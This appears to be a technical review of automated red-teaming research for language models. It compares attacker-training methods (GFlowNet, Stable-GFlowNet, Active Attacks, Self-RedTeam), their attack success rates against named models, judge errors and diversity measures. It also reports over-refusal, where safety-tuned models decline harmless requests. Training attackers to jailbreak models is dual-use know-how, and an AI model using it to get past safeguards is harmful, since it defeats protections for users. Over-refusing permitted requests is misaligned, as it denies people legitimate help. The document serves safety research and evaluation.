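| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
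| Untrained, shown five example attacks | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% |
| Supervised training on 3,003 existing attacks | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Policy gradient without a diversity reward | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| Both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

The attacker trained by policy gradient wrote almost the same text every time. That text worked on Gemma and Mistral but failed completely on the other nine models, which shows the risk to a developer of relying on one attack. The two-stage attacker did best on every unseen model except Mistral. In a separate test, an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded against GPT-4o with 65% of its texts.

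The GFlowNet stage alone did worse against Gemma than an untrained attacker with five examples in its prompt. Most of the final success came from the supervised stage, which doesn't sample in proportion to reward. A supervised loss rises steeply if the attacker gives a tiny probability to any text saved from the first stage, so the attacker has to cover all of them. This amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes as the direction that covers every mode. Minimising it normally requires samples from the ideal distribution, and the saved texts are a rough substitute.

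The first stage still helped find attacks. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, it collected 9,021 texts that passed the thresholds, while the curiosity-driven attacker collected none. But Hong and colleagues' own curiosity-driven attacker found 196 successful prompts against the same model, so this baseline may have been badly tuned, or the judge may have been stricter than theirs.

The first stage took nearly 42 hours and the supervised stage about two. The supervised stage also let Lee and colleagues reuse the saved texts against a new target. They scored the texts again on that target, kept the successful ones and repeated only the supervised stage. The retrained attacker had higher success rates than the old one used unchanged.

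They then safety-tuned copies of Gemma on 1,024 attacks from each method, paired with refusals. The copy tuned on the two-stage attacker's attacks best resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers, and none of the other copies resisted the two-stage attacker. The comparison was a rather weak test, because one competing set contained near-copies of a single text and another contained no successful attacks.

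Zhao and colleagues object that the approach depends on an initial set of 3,003 curated attacks. They see a "chicken and egg" dilemma because proportional sampling doesn't specifically reward the attacker for searching for kinds of failure it has never produced. They have a point, since a replay buffer can only repeat successes already found, whereas a novelty reward does reward the attacker for looking elsewhere. But the initial attacks were far from sufficient, since an attacker trained only to imitate them succeeded 3.9% of the time against Gemma.

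### Stable-GFlowNet

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace much of the remaining instability and collapse to the estimate of Z. If the estimate is far too low, every sampled text appears to have too little probability, so training reinforces whatever the attacker happens to write, including failures. Their *contrastive* loss avoids the estimate by comparing two texts:

L(x₁, x₂) = ( log[ π(x₁) / π(x₂) ] − log[ R(x₁) / R(x₂) ] )²

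In the opening example, the cookbook question has twice the reward of the oven question, so this loss is zero when the attacker writes the cookbook question twice as often. Computing the loss doesn't require knowing the sum of all the rewards.

Averaged over all pairs in a batch, the loss equals twice the variance of log π(x) − log R(x). Bartoldson and colleagues had already used a loss equal to that variance in 2025, when they replaced the learned Z with a batch average.

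Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold, because a small difference may only reflect randomness in the target's answers. But if the cookbook and oven questions are equally successful, training never compares them directly, even when the attacker writes one a hundred times as often as the other. Comparisons with less successful texts have to correct the imbalance. The paper proves that the optimum stays the same if a chain of permitted comparisons connects all texts.

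The fluency safeguard replaces the reference-model term in the reward. It averages the log-probabilities of the k least likely tokens in a text and sets the reward to zero if the average is below a threshold. Suppose a question has 17 ordinary tokens with a log-probability of −2 and three garbled ones at −12. The average over all 20 is −3.5, a perplexity of about 33, which might pass an ordinary fluency test. The average over the worst three is −12, so the safeguard would reject the question. A text that passes keeps its full reward, however unlikely it is under the reference model.

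The researchers measured variety by counting unique attacks, treating successful texts with similar embeddings as one attack. The table shows the count for each combination of loss and fluency rule, before they added the filter.

| Fluency rule | Trajectory balance | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by the reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum log-probability for the whole text | 65 | 78 |
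| Minimum log-probability for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Adding the filter raised the count from 108 to 121 and the ASR from 82.9% to 92.2%. But the largest proportional gain came from replacing the reference-model term, which alone raised the count from 14 to 67 with the old loss. That replacement changed the attacker's target distribution, whereas the new loss only helped the attacker get closer to it.

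In the main comparison, the attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the target was the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Each method supplied 1,024 texts, and Llama Guard 3 judged the target's answers.

| Method | ASR | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| Curiosity-driven | 36.8% | 4 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
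| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The ordinary GFlowNet had about 960 successes, but they formed only 18 groups. That is more than PPO's three, but still hard to reconcile with the claim that proportional sampling avoids collapse. Counting groups also favours attackers that succeed often. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker trained on several other models, had only about 75 successes, nearly all unique. Stable-GFlowNet found the largest number of distinct attacks in a fixed number of attempts, though its successes were less varied than Jailbreak-R1's.

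Kwon and colleagues then safety-tuned copies of the target on attacks from different methods. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5% of the time against the copy tuned on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time against the copy tuned on Stable-GFlowNet attacks. Results on unseen models were much less consistent. Against Llama 3.2 3B, Stable-GFlowNet averaged 15% (with a reported spread of 17 points) and the ordinary GFlowNet averaged 32% (with a spread of 32).

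### Reproducing the judge's errors

Without a fluency rule, attackers trained with either loss found no attacks. The judge scored gibberish at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and Kwon and colleagues describe the attackers as stuck in a local minimum where they collected these scores. But even a perfectly trained attacker would have produced mostly gibberish, because it samples in proportion to reward. If there are a million garbled strings for every fluent attack, and a garbled string scores 0.2 while a fluent attack scores 1, the attacker produces 200,000 garbled strings for each fluent attack.

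The judge's mistakes cause the same problem when the questions are fluent. Suppose the recipe company's reference model writes cookbook questions 4% of the time, Texan-oven questions 1%, and questions about an oven with the model number 450F 5%. The judge gives the answers to all three kinds a score of 0.9 and everything else almost zero, but it is wrong about the 450F answers, which are correct. With γ at 1, the ideal attacker writes the three kinds 40%, 10% and 50% of the time, so half of its recorded successes are false. Changing β wouldn't help because the scores are equal.

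A reward maximiser might have produced only false successes, or none. Proportional sampling at least keeps the real attacks in the collection, and people can check a random sample to estimate how many of the rest are false successes.

### Taking the reward away from old attacks

A developer can also keep an attacker that maximises reward and change the rewards during training. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) introduces two ways to do this, Defender and Teamplay. Defender withholds the reward for prompts the attacker has already discovered, so the attacker has to keep looking for new ones. Teamplay trains two attackers together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward, which pushes them towards different texts. The paper reports that both techniques made existing reinforcement-learning attackers more effective and more varied.

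Defender's value depends on what counts as the same prompt. A rule that blocks only exact repeats would let the recipe attacker earn the reward again by changing "white loaf" to "brown loaf". A rule based on embeddings would share the weaknesses of other embedding measures.

Teamplay makes the two attackers differ from each other, but it doesn't necessarily make either one's questions varied. One could ask only about the American cookbook and the other only about the Texan oven. The KL term also has no upper limit, and an attacker can easily increase it by writing strange text that its partner would almost never write. A developer would probably need a separate fluency rule or a cap on the term.

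### Safety-tuning the target between rounds

*Active Attacks* changes the rewards by safety-tuning the target between rounds of attacker training. In each round, the attacker trains for a fixed number of steps, and the system then tunes the target on the successful attacks found so far, paired with refusals. It resets the attacker to its original parameters and empties the replay buffer before the next round. After five rounds, a final attacker learns to imitate the successful attacks from all of them.

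If the first recipe attacker settles on the American cookbook, the company trains the assistant to answer those questions in Celsius. The second attacker then gets no reward from the cookbook, and may find the Texan oven. Each attacker can collapse onto one tactic without ruining the final collection, as long as the tactics differ. Resetting the attacker probably matters a great deal, because in Tava's co-training experiments, where the same attacker continued throughout, updating the target did not stop the attacker from narrowing.

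The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker, GFlowNet training, and four small targets. The researchers gave the reinforcement-learning methods the same number of reward queries. For each method, they tuned a copy of each target on 1,024 of that method's attacks, then measured the share of attacks from all the methods that the copy resisted. The average was 99.7% for *Active Attacks*, 91.0% for the ordinary GFlowNet and 82.9% for the curiosity-driven attacker. Tuning on *Active Attacks* texts collected against the smallest target also protected nine other models, which then resisted 97% to 99% of attacks. With the ordinary GFlowNet's texts, the range was 56% to nearly 100%.

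The paper's best-known number, a gain of more than 400 times, is a ratio of success rates against two different targets, not an improvement over a baseline. *Active Attacks* succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target tuned on GFlowNet attacks, and the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target tuned on *Active Attacks*. The smaller rate is also very sensitive to chance. If it pools three runs of 1,024 attacks, it represents about two successes, and a third would have cut the ratio to about 320. It is more informative to compare how often each target resisted the other method's attacks, which was 99.9% for the target tuned on *Active Attacks* and 68.7% for the one tuned on GFlowNet attacks.

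To measure variety, the researchers had Llama Guard 2 assign each attack to a category of harm, then calculated how often two attacks from the same method fell into different categories. They introduced this *categorical distance* because earlier attackers had scored well on embedding distance while staying within one or two categories. *Active Attacks* scored higher on the new measure, and its variety rose over the five rounds before levelling off. But Llama Guard 2 had also supplied the reward, and its categories describe an attack's topic more than its tactic.

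The extra rounds of safety tuning added 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training, or roughly 6%. The tuned target did about as well as the original on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests don't measure whether it refuses harmless requests, which is the most likely side effect of training on refusals alone. Over-refusal could also keep the next attacker from finding any attacks. If the recipe assistant learned to decline every question about ovens, none of the remaining attacks would earn a reward.

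### Self-play between attacker and defender

Self-play updates the attacker and the target together instead of in separate rounds. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that a fixed target encourages both collapse and reward hacking. They cited a collapsed attacker that devoted 54.7% of its questions to stealing and 23.1% to killing. They instead had a population of attackers play a game against targets over several turns of conversation, and measured how much the attackers' strategies differed.

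Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one language model play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, and the other role receives only the finished text.

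The attacker's reward adds up four parts:

- a reward if the answer is harmful;
- a reward if the defender refuses a harmless request or fails to refuse a harmful one;
- a reward for using the required format;
- a reward for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless.

The defender receives the opposite of the first two rewards, plus a format reward of its own. The attacker can win by provoking an unnecessary refusal, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

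Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns the defender zero. Since the defender could refuse everything, its average reward at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer with a negative reward, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the average below zero, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

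Safety here means what the judge rates as safe, and the proof does not guarantee that the attacks will be varied. The real training also differs from the ideal game. Its reward penalises some refusals, the attacker has to stay close to its original request, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

In the experiments, the self-play attacker's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by semantic similarity, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, the fixed-defender attacker used one tactic 86.3% of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 for the fixed-defender attacker and 4.6 for the self-play attacker. Only about 60% of the fixed-defender attacker's rewrites kept the intent of the original request.

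The base model's perplexity on the attacks also rose, from 8.62 to 24.74. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence of new strategies, but less natural wording would raise perplexity too.

A changing defender was not enough to produce this variety. When the researchers removed the private reasoning, self-play gave the least varied attacks of all, even though the defender was still learning. Sharing one network between the roles may also matter, because training the defender also changes the attacker. The experiments don't isolate that effect.

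The table shows how training affected Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a defender. The first two columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to disguised harmful requests from two test collections. The third gives the model's win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness. Some versions also trained on ordinary conversations.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
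| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Self-play gave better protection than fixed attacks, with or without the conversations, and took 44% to 48% longer without them. The link between varied attacks and a safer defender is weaker than one might expect. The version without private reasoning had the least varied attacks, yet its defender was about as safe as the one trained with reasoning. But removing the reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B answer only 52.8% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, compared with 93.6% when it had both reasoning and conversations.

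Liu and colleagues also show that a low rate of harmful answers can be misleading. They tested an existing defence, LLM-LAT, which made Llama 3.1 8B refuse almost all harmful requests, but the share of harmless test requests the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Self-RedTeam largely avoided that side effect, but its defenders were still far from the safety the proof describes. X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% after self-play. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes one message per game, so its defender was not trained against attacks that build up over a conversation.

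## Judging whether one balance is better than another

A developer can't rank DiveR-CT, Stable-GFlowNet and Self-RedTeam by their published success and diversity figures. The experiments used different targets, judges and ways of counting, and each of these can greatly change a success rate even when the attacker stays the same.

### What a success rate depends on

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and are measured accurately. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical trial. It would make no sense to prefer a new treatment because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

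The paper found a mismatch of this kind in an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. *Generation exploitation*, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings, had an ASR of 89%. *Greedy coordinate gradient*, which searches for a string to add to the request, had an ASR of 31%. But generation exploitation collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while greedy coordinate gradient collected only one. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

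The choice of goals also matters. In one collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests, between 31% and 52% succeeded without any attack, depending on the target. The researchers read the ten requests about political activities and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Repeated goals also distort the average. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for the same kind of instructions, so a single weakness can count 24 times.

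A comparison can be unfair even when both sides use the same judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two targets that each fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge detects 76% of the first target's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable answers, but detects 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. The same distortion can affect a comparison of two attackers, since nonsense strings may make the target ramble and some judges misclassify rambling as compliance.

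### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A paper that reports ASR@8 can therefore show a figure about four times as high as a paper that reports the average over attempts, for the same attacker.

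A collapsed attacker gains less from retries because its attempts tend to succeed or fail together. All three attackers below have an average ASR of 20%.

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@8 |
|---|---|
| 20% for every goal | 83% |
| 40% for half the goals, 0% for the rest | 49% |
| 100% for a fifth of the goals, 0% for the rest | 20% |

The last row describes an attacker that writes the same text eight times for each goal, against a target that always gives the same answer to the same text, so the other seven attempts add nothing. However, a small gain from retries doesn't prove that the attacker has collapsed, since some goals may be much harder than others.

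A large gain doesn't prove the attacks are varied, either, because the target's own randomness can produce it. In experiments on two Llama 2 chat models, *Comparison requires valid measurement* found that about 20% of requests succeeded on a single try at most sampling temperatures, but the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which was often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

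The researchers also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attacks had a reported rate of 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The researchers recommend plain repetition as a baseline for any attack that gets many tries. For a trained attacker, a developer could send one of its texts eight times and compare the result with that of sending eight different texts once each. The difference would be an estimate of how much the attacker's variety contributes.

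Scoring attackers by the best of many attempts can also hide differences between them. Tava reported both measures for the three co-trained attackers against the original target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Any of eight, before training | 15% | 23% | 19% |
| First attempt, after training | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| Any of eight, after training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

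After training, ASR@8 no longer distinguishes the runs, and it doesn't show that the attacks lost well over a third of their spread. For OpenAI's safety experiment, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports 100% success on the best of ten attempts at each goal, both for the attacker trained only on the moderation score, which had almost no diversity, and for the more varied attackers trained on several attempts.

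### StrongREJECT and empty successes

Souly and colleagues argue that many published success rates are too high because judges count any answer that isn't a refusal. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, contains 313 forbidden requests and a judge that also considers whether the answer would help the person asking. A language model decides whether the target refused, and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

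(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. But because the score averages specificity and convincingness, a completely vague answer that sounds fully convincing still scores 0.5.

To test the judge, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and used the median rating. The table shows each judge's average error, which is positive if the judge overrated the attacks. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of 17 attack methods against GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

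| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Searching for refusal phrases overrated attacks by almost half the scale and tended to rank them in the wrong order. The moderation service underrated attacks and also ranked them badly. This is a reason to be cautious about the success rates in OpenAI's safety experiment, which came from the same service, though possibly a different version.

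Souly and colleagues also found that attacks which overcome refusals tend to make the target less capable. They first tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Since Dolphin already answers harmful requests, the attacks could affect only the quality of its answers. The attacks that worked best against refusals in other models tended to lower that quality most. They then applied the attacks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o and saw the same pattern in its scores. An attacker rewarded for any answer that isn't a refusal may therefore learn attacks that make the target's answers useless.

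In a later comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six judges on two collections of human-labelled answers, using the same language model for the five that needed one. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both collections. StrongREJECT came second.

One collection contained 330 answers that were not refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them as successes. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Mu published.

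| | Marked as successes | Implied ASR | Share of these that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 22.1% | |
| JADES | 77 | 23.3% | 13% |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 24.2% | 19% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 25.8% | 35% |

The judges' ASRs are close to the human ASR because missed successes partly cancel false ones, but these errors don't cancel in a diversity score. If a developer used the JailbreakBench judge to select successful attacks and then measured their diversity, about a third of those attacks would not have worked. The team that proposed JADES also built one of the two collections, which might have favoured it, but JADES also led on the other.

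### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, where researchers describe a population by its effective number of species. For n texts, the developer fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, so that each text has a similarity of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares of the population. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

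Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Three simple cases show what it counts.

| Collection | Eigenvalues of K/n | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| n identical texts | one is 1, the rest are 0 | exp(0) = 1 |
| n unrelated texts | all are 1/n | exp(log n) = n |
| Two unrelated texts, each copied n/2 times | two are ½, the rest are 0 | exp(log 2) = 2 |

If the two texts in the last row make up 90% and 10% of the collection, the score falls to 1.38. By this measure, a collection of recipe questions in which nine-tenths mention an American cookbook and one-tenth mention a Texan oven is therefore not much more diverse than one in which none mention the oven.

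Average distance is less informative when there are many kinds of text. When the number of equally common, unrelated kinds rises from 10 to 50, average distance rises only from 0.90 to 0.98, while the Vendi score rises from 10 to 50. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items, varying the number of groups, how evenly the items were spread among them, or how different the groups were. Average pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did worse than several others on all three tests. Graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, did best overall. The real texts in these tests were Wikipedia texts grouped by topic, so a measure that did well may still miss differences in attack tactics.

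Vendi scores are hard to compare between collections of different sizes. The earlier collection of 100 texts with pairwise similarities of 0.5 scored about 19. With 1,000 such texts the score would be about 63, although the larger collection is no more varied in any way that a developer would care about. Faults in the similarity measure also affect the score, so padding can raise it too.

### Which attacks to count, and with which measure

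Friedman and Dieng advise using their diversity score alongside a measure of quality. For attacks, the obvious measure of quality is success, since it is easy to write varied texts that fail. The simplest way to combine the two is to measure diversity only among successful attacks, as Zhao and colleagues did.

A developer should compare Vendi scores on collections of the same size. If one attacker succeeds 900 times in 1,000 attempts and another succeeds 100 times, the developer should first draw 100 of the first attacker's successes at random. This ignores how much more often the first attacker succeeded, so it also helps to report how many distinct successes each attacker found with the same number of queries.

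A diversity measure is no longer an independent test once it has been used as the reward. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* found that attackers did better on whichever kind of diversity they were rewarded for, overall or style. Human reading of the attacks was more revealing, because those from the curiosity-driven baseline looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their seemingly high diversity scores.

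Evaluating with a different embedding model may not help, because the two models can have the same flaw. Even a language-model judge can have it, as RL-Hammer's padded attacks showed.

### Designing a fairer comparison

Suppose attacker A succeeds 80% of the time with a Vendi score of 12, and attacker B succeeds 60% of the time with a score of 20. Neither is better on both measures. But if the developer lowers the weight on success until A also succeeds 60% of the time, and A's score rises to 25, A is the better choice at that success rate. Comparing diversity at matched success, as Zhao and colleagues did, shows which attacker is better at one success rate. Repeating the comparison at several rates traces each attacker's trade-off curve. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much success the developer needs. Each attacker should also get the same amount of tuning, because otherwise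 the comparison may measure how much effort the researchers put into their own method.

A judge that neither attacker trained on should then score the attacks. People should read a random sample of the attacks it marks as successful, without knowing which attacker wrote each one, so that they don't favour either method. They can label each attack's tactic and check the target's answer, then count the tactics and estimate how many of the successes are false.

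Small samples make even a well-designed comparison uncertain. In Tava's first run, the finished attacker succeeded on its first attempt for 73% of goals in one sample of its texts and 85% in another, partly overlapping sample. With only 26 goals, the 95% confidence interval around 73% runs from about 54% to 86%. Souly and colleagues calculate that an average score over 313 requests is accurate to within about 0.05 with 90% confidence, even in the worst case. They consider this enough for researchers developing an attack but not for a definitive measure of a model's safety.

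Tava repeatedly resampled the goals and got an interval of 0.57 to 0.70 for the remaining spread in the first run. This interval accounts for the choice of goals but not for differences between training runs, which need a separate estimate. With three runs and normally distributed results, a 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side. Some of OpenAI's attackers varied so much between runs that such an interval would rule out very little.

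When a target has become hard to break, the problem is that too few attacks succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on rare target failures and cites earlier warnings that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If the attacker has collapsed onto one tactic, its 300 attacks are not independent, and the developer has learned little more than that this tactic doesn't work.

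### Do varied attacks make better safety-tuning data?

Several experiments suggest that more varied attacks are more useful for safety training. Zhao and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and *Active Attacks* all found that targets tuned on their more varied attacks resisted unseen attacks better. Su and colleagues also cite studies of other language tasks in which varied training data improved models and compensated for having less data. But the safety experiments compared whole methods, which differed in more than the variety of their attacks.

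The amount of data is the easiest difference to remove. Zhao and colleagues largely did so by mixing each method's attacks with the same set of ordinary instructions in the same ratio. But comparing equal numbers of attacks doesn't show how many narrow ones would have the same effect as a given number of varied ones. To find out, a developer could tune separate copies of the target on 100 and on 1,000 attacks from each kind of collection.

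Severity is harder to equalise. Zhao and colleagues kept every attack whose answer had a toxicity score above 0.5, so one method's collection could contain mostly borderline cases and another's mostly flagrant ones. The attacks could also differ in how openly they ask for something harmful. Tuning a target on blatant requests may affect it differently from tuning it on innocent-looking questions, regardless of how varied either set is. Matching the collections on both the judge's scores and the openness of the requests would separate these effects from the effect of diversity.

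OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks is good evidence that the company finds them useful. But a production model changes in many other ways between versions, so we can't tell from its improvement how much the variety of those attacks contributed.

The most serious gap is that neither the four tests of general ability that Zhao and colleagues report nor those used for *Active Attacks* were designed to detect refusals of harmless requests. Varied attacks could make such refusals more common. If the attacks resemble many kinds of ordinary question and the target learns to refuse them all, it may also refuse more of the harmless requests that real users make.

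Tava checked for this during co-training, using 56 harmless prompts, and found at most two additional refusals. The training data included helpful answers to harmless requests, which probably limited the increase. However, a test this small could easily miss an increase of a few percentage points. Every run also used the same success-only reward, so the test can't show whether more varied attacks would have caused more or fewer refusals.
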